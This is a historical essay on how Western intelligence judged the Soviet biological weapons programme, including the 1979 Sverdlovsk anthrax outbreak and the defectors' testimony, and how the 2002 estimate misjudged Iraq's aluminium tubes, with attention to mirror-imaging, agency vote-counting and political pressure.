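The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, and by then Britain had proposed a treaty to ban the weapons altogether. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

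Some of the pressure for the programme came from Soviet biologists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science lagged far behind, and he told party leaders that it had military uses. Zilinskas repeats a remark credited to Ovchinnikov, possibly apocryphal, that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Foreign analysts had little chance of observing such lobbying.

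The Ministry of Defence already had institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. In 1973 the government added Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but worked mostly for the military. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, wrote in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its sites. The ministries of agriculture and health also took part in the programme. Leitenberg counts 40–50 facilities in all, including at least seven or eight standby plants that could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

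Each secret activity had a cover story, which Soviet officials called a legend. Leitenberg's slides for the University of Maryland describe two layers of cover. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian research. Anyone who learned that it also did military work heard that the work was defensive, which the treaty allowed. Only people with a special clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

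This secrecy is one reason the staff figures vary so much. Davis put Biopreparat's workforce at 50,000 or more and the Ministry of Defence's at another 15,000. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, also gives a total of about 65,000, but places only 30,000 of them in Biopreparat and the rest in other ministries. The Irish Times' obituary of the first major defector, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, mentions "several thousand scientists and technicians" in Biopreparat. The larger figures probably include everyone the system employed, including workshop and garage staff and many people who believed they were making vaccines. None of the figures shows how many people knowingly worked on weapons.

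The arsenal was less advanced than the research. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents with the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. The delivery systems were bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States.

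### Western estimates before 1979

American analysts had looked at Vozrozhdeniye Island long before the treaty. Smithson describes a 1965 report based on captured German files and overhead pictures from 1957, which showed buildings and security that would have suited a biological test site. But the analysts declined to call it one because the test grids were small and did not resemble American proving grounds, the island had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. The Soviets did test biological weapons there. The analysts had asked whether the site looked like one Americans would build, a form of mirror-imaging.

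In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviets were researching biological weapons and could probably retaliate in kind, but that political considerations would "weigh very heavily" against their using them first. This estimate informed Nixon's decision to give up the American programme. Smithson calls it "far off the mark", which seems harsh. By her own account, Soviet commanders had lost interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, and the leadership did not approve the expansion until 1971. The estimate may have been reasonable when the CIA wrote it. The larger problem is that Western governments made so little effort to check whether it was still true.

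### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which in October 1979 described a germ accident somewhere in Russia that had killed thousands. That month the CIA circulated an émigré's account of 40–60 deaths. The agency knew of a suspected biological weapons site in the city, but it treated an accident there as only one possible explanation and considered the evidence too weak to attribute the deaths to an illegal stock of biological agent. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, came to the same view.

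More detailed reports in early 1980 led analysts to re-examine satellite pictures and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The DIA also had four Soviet informants. The most important, a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims, reported symptoms that did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin.

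In March 1980 an interagency committee combined this evidence in the assessment published as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee judged that the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by inhaling spores, and that an accident at the military facility had caused it. It inferred from the number of victims that the facility held more agent than any peaceful purpose required. It concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare programme there.

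The State Department agreed that the accident was evidence of weapons stocks, but found too little evidence that the facility was currently producing weapons. The leak in April 1979 could show what was in the building that day, but not what was happening there a year later. The department may have been right to doubt that Sverdlovsk was producing weapons, because Wampler and Blanton report that the Soviets had to stop making anthrax there after the accident and built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. But a pause at one site did not mean that the whole programme had stopped. By October 1981 the other agencies had moved closer to the State Department's position. A working group of the same committee still saw a high probability that the Soviets kept some anthrax for weapons, but called an active programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible".

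The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. In March 1980 its official news agency, Tass, argued that anthrax was common among livestock in the region and that the United States was using a natural outbreak to revive the arms race. American analysts rejected this, but people had continued to fall ill and die for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores to explain. The analysts therefore proposed that later victims had also been infected by eating meat from cattle that the cloud had contaminated.

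### Why outside scientists found the meat story plausible

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Much of it was second-hand, and Meselson noticed that it contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, although the agencies' explanation assumed that some victims had caught the disease from meat. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April said he had seen nothing extraordinary. This was weak evidence, because a foreigner with no access to the hospitals might well have noticed nothing unusual, whatever the cause of the outbreak.

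In August 1986 Soviet health officials gave Meselson a detailed three-day briefing in Moscow. He told American officials afterwards that the Soviet account was not yet satisfactory but "seemed to hang together". The State Department complained that he had not pursued "tough questions". In October a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences went to Moscow and heard that the cattle had eaten improperly sterilised bone meal made from infected carcasses, and that people had then sold the beef illegally.

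One participant concluded in a 1986 memo, the Meselson Archive's *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true". He dismissed most émigré testimony as hearsay from people who did not understand the different forms of anthrax. But he treated the secret military facilities as a separate matter from the outbreak and urged Washington to keep pressing Moscow about them. He was wrong about the outbreak, but his advice would have protected American policy from that error because it did not depend on what had caused the outbreak.

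Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in three American cities in April 1988, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. The CIA was not persuaded, and in a May 1988 paper subtitled "The Deception Continues", its analysts criticised, among other things, the Soviet claim that so many victims were men because the male head of a household always received the largest portion of meat.

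The scientists held their view because they preferred clinical data from doctors to rumours, as they would have in any other epidemic, and because they distrusted the accusers. In 1982 American agencies had estimated that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a fungal toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated.

But Soviet officials had chosen which doctors the visitors met and which data they saw, and had kept them out of Sverdlovsk. The visitors would have heard a consistent story whether the meat account was true or officials had spent seven years preparing a false one, so its consistency should have changed their minds very little. The roadblocks and decontamination trucks were better evidence because nobody had selected them for an American audience.

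### The field study of 1992–1994

The Soviet account lost credibility as the Soviet Union collapsed. In August 1990 the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military site. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President Bush that the American accusation was correct. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

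The team first investigated how the victims had caught the disease. Autopsy slides of tissue from between the lungs showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team then used interviews, documents and lists of victims to work out where each person had lived and worked. They mapped these places and compared them with weather records.

*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line, which was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by contaminated meat would not be expected to follow the wind. Meselson, having tested his own earlier view, abandoned it and concluded with his team that an aerosol from the facility had caused the epidemic.

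The study also explained how one release could have caused deaths over nearly two months. The researchers rediscovered work from the 1950s which indicated that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause illness. The second route of infection that American analysts had proposed was therefore unnecessary.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) was right about the main point but wrong about several details.

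| Question | DIA's view in 1986 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the anthrax come from? | The military facility in Sverdlovsk | The same facility |
| How did people catch it? | Mainly by inhaling spores; some perhaps through skin or food | By inhaling spores |
| What went wrong? | A pressurised system probably exploded | Maintenance staff failed to replace a filter |
| How many died? | Reportedly hundreds | At least 68 |
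| How much escaped? | Up to 10 kg | Disputed, from milligrams to kilograms |

The émigré's rumour of 40–60 deaths, which the CIA received in October 1979, was closer to the truth than most later figures.

Experts still disagree about how much anthrax escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, while American weapons specialists insisted it was pounds. Smithson gives about 100 grams. The amount mattered because the agencies had used it as evidence of purpose. The DIA's booklet associated milligrams or grams with a laboratory accident and anything from 50 grams to 300 kilograms with an accident in production. A laboratory might have been doing permitted defensive research. If Meselson's estimate is right, the agencies were wrong in 1980 to infer an illegal quantity of anthrax from the number of victims, even though the Soviet programme was illegal.

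### Why the scale stayed hidden

By the mid-1980s American agencies knew a good deal about Soviet intentions but much less about how the programme was organised. The DIA's booklet correctly said that the Soviet Union had made biotechnology a national priority in 1974 and that the military was using it to develop new agents. But its section on organisation described the army's Chemical Troops and did not mention Biopreparat. According to Smithson, other American reports identified at least seven military facilities and the secret council that supervised the work, and raised the possibility that civilian ministries were involved. Koblentz (2009) argues that intelligence on the Soviet programme was "better than commonly understood". That is fair if the test is whether the agencies detected a violation, but they did poorly at establishing the programme's size, having identified at least seven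 of its 40–50 sites.

Government officials doubted even the correct parts of the estimates. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said of the estimates, "They went beyond the evidence too many times." Officials who had seen weak claims about toxins had some reason to discount stronger claims about anthrax.

The evidence was hard to interpret because almost everything a biological weapons programme needs also has a civilian use. A vaccine plant has fermenters, dangerous microbes and high-level containment, just as a weapons plant does. A photograph of a missile on a launch pad has no comparable innocent explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts would see large fermenters at 90 per cent of weapons plants and 80 per cent of legitimate ones. An analyst who thought a plant equally likely to be either, and then saw fermenters, should raise the probability that it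 was a weapons plant only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

Satellites helped analysts less with biological weapons than they had with missiles. At Stepnogorsk, analysts could recognise the bunkers, but they could not tell from the outside that the other buildings held huge production lines. Roland Inlow had checked the missile estimates by looking for the workers and factories that a large programme would need. Analysts could not easily repeat this check for biological weapons, because a large pharmaceutical industry also needs scientists, fermenters and growth media, and the Soviet Union had good reasons to want one.

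Few people in Western governments were looking for a Soviet biological weapons programme. Davis recalled that after 1969 these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experienced specialists retire or move to other work. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat as "nebulous". In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis said that by the 1980s there were considerable worries in London about Soviet compliance, but that others had poured "a lot of cold water" on them. The shortage of expertise outlasted the Cold War. In 2005 *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, by an American commission on weapons intelligence, pointed out that an analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult thousands of Americans who did such work daily, while the last American biological weapons programme had ended 35 years earlier.

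The American decision to disarm also encouraged mirror-imaging. Nixon had reasoned that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and many British and American officials assumed that Soviet leaders would reach the same conclusion. Davis called this "nuclear blindness". The 1969 announcement had also given the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the American programme had failed to make usable ones, although it had succeeded.

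Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States. Many did not believe that it had really ended its biological weapons programme, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that American work continued. Soviet intelligence never found a site where this work could have been taking place. If officials had treated that failure as evidence, they should have become less confident over the years that a secret American programme existed.

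American deception may have contributed to this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council did not learn of the operation until 1971, when officials ended it. Historians disagree about its effect. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as suggesting that it may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work. In his 2014 testimony Leitenberg concluded that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty, because he found no sign of such influence in the Central Committee papers or in his interviews with officials. However, those papers date from 1986 to 1992,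 so they are limited evidence about a decision taken in 1971.

The treaty gave outsiders no way to check compliance. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Without inspections, a Western government that suspected a particular institute of weapons work could ask Moscow for an explanation and then had to decide whether to believe it.

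### Pasechnik and the 1991 visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. He told his debriefers that his institute belonged to a large network that was developing weapons, including genetically modified agents, behind a civilian front. British and American officials could now connect places and projects that had seemed unrelated.

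Between May 1990 and July 1991, Leitenberg writes, senior American and British officials privately pressed the Soviet leadership on as many as fifteen occasions to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. Soviet diplomats also knew the denials were false. When Ken Alibek, then deputy director of Biopreparat, delivered a draft reply to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

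The Soviet government also tried to reassure its critics by letting them visit its facilities. A joint British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites in January 1991. According to Smithson, the Politburo had approved a plan to show visitors only facilities that staff had carefully cleaned, and Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume afterwards. Employees memorised cover stories and hid whatever incriminating equipment they could move.

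Western experts visited seven sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. Their hosts had not been able to move everything, and the experts found special milling equipment, chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, and buildings protected by earth banks. Staff told them that research on smallpox was under way, and the experts concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work on plague. Some laboratories had far stronger containment than the work their hosts described would have required. The equipment would have revealed little in a satellite picture, but it revealed much more when the experts could compare it with what staff said it was for. The experts could also draw on months of interviews with Pasechnik, which earlier analysts did not have.

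The visits did not end the programme. Smithson faults London and Washington for applying too little pressure, while Leitenberg thinks they were reluctant to weaken Gorbachev further as he lost control of the country. Soviet experts visited American facilities in return in December 1991, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist before they got home. Military leaders then asked Alibek and others for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the programme. Yeltsin instead acknowledged it in January 1992 and banned it that April. In September Russian officials admitted that offensive work had continued until March 1992.

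### How far to trust the defectors

Pasechnik could describe his own institute first-hand, but he knew much less about the rest of the system. Alibek, who defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, had a wider view, and claims in *Biohazard* to have given American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) cautions that the defectors and other former employees came from the nominally civilian side, and that nobody from the Ministry of Defence has spoken truthfully about the military side. Even senior managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to follow the highest-level decisions, so their statements about war plans are weaker evidence than their statements about laboratories.

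Other sources support Pasechnik's and Alibek's central claims. Western visitors saw the laboratories, Yeltsin admitted the violation, and a Central Committee secretary informed Gorbachev in a May 1990 memorandum that by 1985 the military had 12 agents and the means of using them. This corroboration distinguishes Pasechnik and Alibek from Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose account of mobile weapons laboratories proved false.

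Alibek's figures need more care, because Smithson reports that the CIA and the Pentagon thought he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year. But when American experts visited Stepnogorsk, a plant Alibek had once run, they found that it could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year. The plant's equipment showed its capacity, but not how much of that capacity had been used. Alibek may therefore have been right about the plants' capacity but overstated their actual output.

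Alibek's claim about long-range missiles is more doubtful. He wrote that in 1988 the military decided to put smallpox and plague on the SS-18, a large missile that could reach the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence that such a weapon existed and noted that Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings. Davis also described missiles armed with plague, and Smithson repeated Alibek's version in 2025, but it is unclear how many independent sources these accounts draw on. Without such a missile, Soviet biological weapons would have endangered Europe and China much more than the American mainland.

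Inspections could have settled some of these questions. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open the military sites, but its negotiators then argued about rules and definitions until the talks collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

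## Iraq's aluminium tubes and the 2002 estimate

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA decided that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the US Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. The specialists were right. But the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 presented the CIA's view as that of "most agencies", and five months later the United States invaded Iraq.

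Secrecy explains this mistake less well than it explains the Soviet cases, because the agencies had samples of the tubes and Iraq had told international inspectors years earlier about a rocket that used the same kind. Two official post-mortems examined what went wrong: the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

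The tubes mattered because there was so little other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In December 2000 the agencies still judged that it had taken no major steps to do so, although they remembered badly underestimating the programme before 1991. The WMD Commission calls the discovery of Iraq's order for the tubes the critical moment in changing the agencies' view.

### What Iraq ordered

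In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), the physicist David Albright traced Iraq's order for the tubes, priced at about $15 each, from a trader in Baghdad through companies in Jordan and Australia to a Chinese factory. The first 2,000 or so left Hong Kong in May 2001, and the Jordanian government seized them when they arrived. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing the tubes this way, whatever it planned to use them for.

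A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed in a closed tube called a rotor. The heavier form of uranium gathers near the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects thousands of them. The rotor must not deform at that speed, and the alloy Iraq wanted, 7075-T6, was strong enough to be a plausible choice.

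The agencies compared the tubes with two early centrifuge designs, named after the engineers Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams. The measurements below come from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | About 900 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
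| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | 2000-series aluminium | Duralumin, an older alloy |

The rocket was the Nasser 81, an Iraqi copy of Italy's Medusa. Iraq had 160,000 of these tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996.

### The argument over centrifuges

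On 10 April 2001 the CIA told policymakers that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It added to its case over the next eighteen months. Iraq had asked for very exact dimensions, seemed willing to pay a high price, hid that it was the buyer and approached many suppliers. A foreign intelligence service reported that Saddam Hussein was following the purchase personally. CIA analysts accepted that the Zippe and Beams centrifuge designs were out of date, but argued that Iraq would build what it could. Centrifuges with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had made without extensive foreign help.

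Most of this evidence fitted rockets equally well. Iraq used front companies even to buy everyday goods that it was allowed to import. An American manufacturer, without the exact dimensions, quoted an Energy Department analyst a price of $19.27 each for similar tubes, while Iraq had agreed to pay at most $17.50. CIA officers who had been at the meeting with the foreign service disagreed about what they had heard about Saddam Hussein's interest.

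The Energy Department also thought the tubes would make poor centrifuges. Their walls were three times as thick as those of the metal rotors in high-speed machines, which would triple the rotor's weight. Their diameter was about half that of the prototype Iraq had run successfully in 1990. Iraq would have needed 12,000–16,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and only Russia and a European consortium were known to have operated more than 10,000. Every machine would also have needed bearings, end caps and a casing, and nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy these in such numbers.

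The CIA's best argument was the tubes' tight tolerances, which seemed unnecessary for a cheap rocket. Army analysts put the permitted variation in wall thickness at 0.1 mm, but the American Mark 66 rocket allowed almost the same, from 0.05 mm under to 0.1 mm over. The Energy Department said that a tube used in a centrifuge as delivered would need tolerances of around 0.01 mm. If Iraq instead planned to machine the walls down from 3.3 mm to 1 mm, it had no reason to pay for a precise initial thickness. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains that a rocket programme might still have asked for such quality because engineers with little confidence in their own skills would try to copy a foreign design as precisely as possible.

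The CIA's comparison chart, which also appeared in the 2002 estimate, made the centrifuge theory look stronger than it was. It gave the wall thickness of a Zippe rotor as 2.8 mm, but Zippe himself confirmed to Energy Department analysts that his walls were never thicker than 1 mm. The chart also omitted the Iraqi rocket tubes, the only item that would have matched in every row.

### What the tests could show

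The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, whether tubes this narrow could enrich uranium. The laboratory said they could, but not well. A centrifuge built from them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's earlier prototype.

CIA contractors then tested whether the tubes could spin fast enough for a centrifuge. They spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the drafters of the October estimate cited the result as a rough sign that the tubes were suitable. In January 2003 the CIA reported further tests in which a tube had run for two hours at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, showed that the contractors had run 31 tests. Only one sample had reached 90,000 revolutions a minute with no apparent damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. Three others deformed between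 95,000 and 100,100 revolutions a minute.

Energy Department analysts drew the opposite conclusion from these results. A rotor has to run day and night for years, so they wanted it to survive 108,000 revolutions a minute, about 20 per cent above its working speed. The samples had failed well short of that. An analyst compared the CIA's reasoning to briefly revving a car engine to 6,500 revolutions a minute and concluding that the car could cross the country with its engine at that speed.

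Even a perfect result in the spin tests would have settled little, because all the agencies already agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges out of the tubes. They disagreed about whether it intended to, which the tests could not show. When Senate staff asked why the CIA had not consulted the Energy Department about the tests, the CIA's centrifuge analyst replied, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

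### What the rocket experts did not check

The CIA also sought the view of the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons. In September 2002 these specialists judged that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rocket motors. They thought the alloy unusual, the dimensions too exact and the walls too thick. CIA analysts became more confident, since the government's recognised experts had apparently ruled out the main alternative.

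The centre's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001 and the IAEA had them on file. They also did not know the specifications of the Medusa. The centre later admitted in writing that light rockets of this sort typically use 7075-T6 aluminium. It had also argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for the rocket force, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. Its analyst had no estimate of how many rockets Iraq made. At about 10,000 rockets a year, the tubes would have lasted six years.

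A CIA officer suggested filling the gap by obtaining the Medusa's measurements, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the request down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst gave the Senate committee a different account, saying he had twice tried and failed to get the information from the foreign government concerned. Either way, the CIA and the DIA did not get the specifications until after the invasion.

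Some analysts knew about the match and explained it as a disguise. The Army centre called Iraq's rocket explanation "a poorly disguised cover story". Invented figures can show how much this assumption mattered. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. If Iraq wanted rockets, the chance that the tubes would match its own rocket is, say, 90 per cent. If it wanted centrifuge rotors, an exact match would be a coincidence, with a chance of, say, 5 per cent. On learning of the match, the analyst should lower the estimate from 80 per cent to about 18 per cent. But an analyst who starts at 80 per cent and thinks Iraq would disguise rotors by copying the rocket's dimensions half the time would lower it only to about 69 per cent.

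Analysts had little reason to expect such a disguise. Calling the tubes rocket parts would not have made them legal to import, and Iraq had been buying tubes of this size since the 1980s. The commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted evidence against it as evidence of deception.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and investigated the rocket explanation on site. They found a working factory, 13,000 finished rockets and a stock of older tubes that had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq now wanted a protective coating. An engineer told them that his ministry had ordered him to make the rockets more accurate without redesigning them. The inspectors matched each approved change in the specifications to a new request to suppliers. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that he had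 found no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets, but the CIA rejected his conclusion in its assessments.

After the war the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, agreed with the IAEA, although it found that Iraq did not strictly need such expensive tubes for its rockets. Iraq had earlier used lower-quality tubes and was accepting them again just before the war. The group attributed the demand for better ones to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. It also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of 120 mm diameter aluminium shafts, a better size for a centrifuge, and was using them up in the rocket programme.

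### How the agencies counted votes

Representatives of the agencies met on 25 September 2002 to agree the text of the estimate. The CIA and the DIA held that the tubes were for centrifuges. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analysed satellite pictures sided with them. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The four-to-two majority allowed the drafters to write "most agencies".

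But the two agencies whose votes created the majority collect intelligence and do not weigh evidence from all sources. The agencies that do were split two against two, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The wording also did not show which side had the government's centrifuge experts. A senior CIA official complained to the commission that under this system the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE" (the Energy Department).

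The Energy Department, the CIA and the DIA all thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department's reasons had nothing to do with the tubes, but the CIA and the DIA said they would not have reached that conclusion without them.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
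| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | Not shown |

Three of the four agencies agreed on the conclusion, but no single argument for it had the support of a majority. Readers who saw only the conclusion would have thought the agencies were confirming one another.

The other evidence was weak. Iraq was trying to buy magnets and machine tools that had many uses. The drafters wrote that many people at a planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges, but those people had worked on a different method of enrichment. The reports connected the magnets with missiles. The Energy Department also gave weight to reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, but these turned out to rest on forged documents. The commission found the forgeries obvious and criticised the agencies for not checking the documents in time.

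The agencies had a better procedure available in the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a standing group of technical specialists whose job was to examine questions like this one. Despite several attempts to convene it, the committee did not meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the agencies voted. The CIA had also sent much of its work on the tubes only to senior officials, so analysts elsewhere could not challenge it. George Tenet, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the Senate committee that he had not heard of the dispute until mid-September 2002, when it was nearly a year and a half old.

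### Three weeks in September

Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002, as Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, and the agencies finished it at the start of October. To save time, the drafters assembled it from existing papers. They took the majority's text on the tubes from a paper in which the CIA had argued its side of the dispute, that the tubes were for centrifuges.

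The agencies held one long meeting instead of several rounds of discussion. In the rush, someone put the State Department's dissent about uranium from Africa into the section on tubes. Several analysts told the Senate committee that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their main conclusions, and the commission agreed. More time probably would not have changed the minds of analysts who had argued about the tubes since 2001. A meeting of the nuclear specialists might have changed the conclusion, but the deadline made such a meeting less likely.

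The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, and opened with a short list of key judgments. The drafters expressed only "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but many readers read only the key judgments, where doubts were harder to find. A CIA analyst told the committee that the unqualified statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess".

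### What the public version left out

The government published a shorter, public paper in the same month. The White House had asked for it in May 2002, before anyone had requested a classified estimate, so the two documents began separately. When officials tried to make them agree, many of the qualifications disappeared.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
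| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" some agents | Iraq has some agents, which it could potentially use against "the U.S. Homeland" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees that they are for centrifuges | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | Most analysts suspect a biological weapon; Air Force intelligence thinks they are mainly for reconnaissance | Most analysts suspect a biological weapon |

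In the disputes over tubes and drones, the dissenting agency had the most expertise, but the public could not know this. Officials told the Senate committee that they never name disagreeing agencies in public papers, because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would believe. That reason was weak by October, since Iraq had declared its rockets in 1996 and the *New York Times* had reported the dispute on 13 September. It also does not explain why the drafters removed the statement that they had little information on chemical weapons.

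Senior officials went further than either document. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the administration played down the dissents.

### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure. Analysts "universally" denied doing so, and a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau also denied it. The CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion in 2003, although he thought analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure to produce papers quickly than any others in the agency's history. The Heritage Foundation read the Senate report as offering no evidence that politics had shaped the analysis.

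These findings are narrower than they appear. The order that set up the commission did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. The commission interviewed several policymakers, but only about how the agencies had formed and communicated their judgments. The Senate committee postponed the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence to a second phase.

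Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries could detect only the crudest interference by asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them. He wrote that the administration had already chosen war and used intelligence to justify it, and that analysts knew which conclusions would be welcome. An analyst who leaned towards those conclusions without noticing would have sincerely denied any pressure. The interviews were therefore unlikely to detect this kind of politicisation, and the denials are only weak evidence against it.

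In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues more broadly that leaders are most tempted to pressure their intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over doubters. He notes that the estimates became more certain in 2002, as the administration was building support for war, and that the agencies did not reconsider when inspectors returned and found nothing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) was more cautious, saying that the same change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

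The tubes case gives each side some support. The CIA reached its conclusion in April 2001, well before the campaign for war, so the campaign cannot explain the original mistake. The campaign may help explain why the CIA refused to look up the Medusa rocket's specifications in September 2002, and why so many agencies joined the majority after the White House had announced that conclusion on television.

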